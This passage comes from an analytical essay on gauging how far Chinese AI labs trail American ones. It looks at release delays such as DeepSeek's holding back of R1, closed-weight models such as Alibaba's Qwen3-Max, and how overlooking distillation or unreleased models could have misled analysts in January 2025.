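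Outsiders know less about how long Chinese labs hold models before releasing them. A lab that is behind has a reason to release quickly, because each new American model makes its own look less impressive. But Chinese labs don't always release immediately. DeepSeek had a version of R1 by 20 November 2024 and didn't publish the weights for another two months.

Some Chinese companies also sell access to their best models without publishing the weights. Alibaba did this with Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025 and Qwen3-Max that September, while continuing to publish smaller models. Anyone with access can test these closed models, but an analyst who measures China's lag from open-weight models alone will overstate it whenever the best Chinese model is closed.

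Closed weights also make testing harder, because testers usually have to send their questions to the developer's servers. If the developer keeps the questions, a held-out benchmark may not stay held out for long. Without the weights, outsiders can't count the model's parameters or look for signs of which chips the developer used.

### What could have misled analysts in January 2025

Overlooking distillation could have caused opposite errors before and after R1. Before R1, someone who thought Chinese laboratories were weak at original research, and forgot that they could learn from American models, would have underestimated how quickly they would catch up. That error was avoidable, because the Shanghai researchers had published their work with o1's answers two months before R1. After R1, the same oversight might have led someone to give DeepSeek too much credit. This error was probably small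 for R1's reasoning, but it could have been larger for V3, because DeepSeek's denial did not cover V3's conversational training.

Unreleased models mainly affected the reaction to R1. Its closest American rival on the market was the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released on 5 December, so the American lead looked like about six weeks. Investors who compared the two chatbots could not try o3, but OpenAI had published o3's results a month before R1 came out. DeepSeek's delay in releasing R1 could have misled forecasters before January, but DeepSeek had hidden even less than OpenAI, since anyone could use a preview of R1 from November.
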